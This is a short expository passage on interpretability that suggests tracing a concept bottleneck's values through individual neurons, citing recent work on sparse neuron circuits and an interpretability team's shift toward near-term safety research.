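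A bottleneck can supply the named concepts while neurons help explain the encoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed a method that traces an output back through the neurons that affect it, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. We could trace a concept value the same way. If a neuron that responds to feeders seemed to supply most of the 0.8 for "yellow breast", we could switch it off and see whether the value fell.

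These studies examined ordinary networks, so their success rates may not carry over to concept encoders. But explaining one concept value is a much smaller task than explaining a whole model. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).
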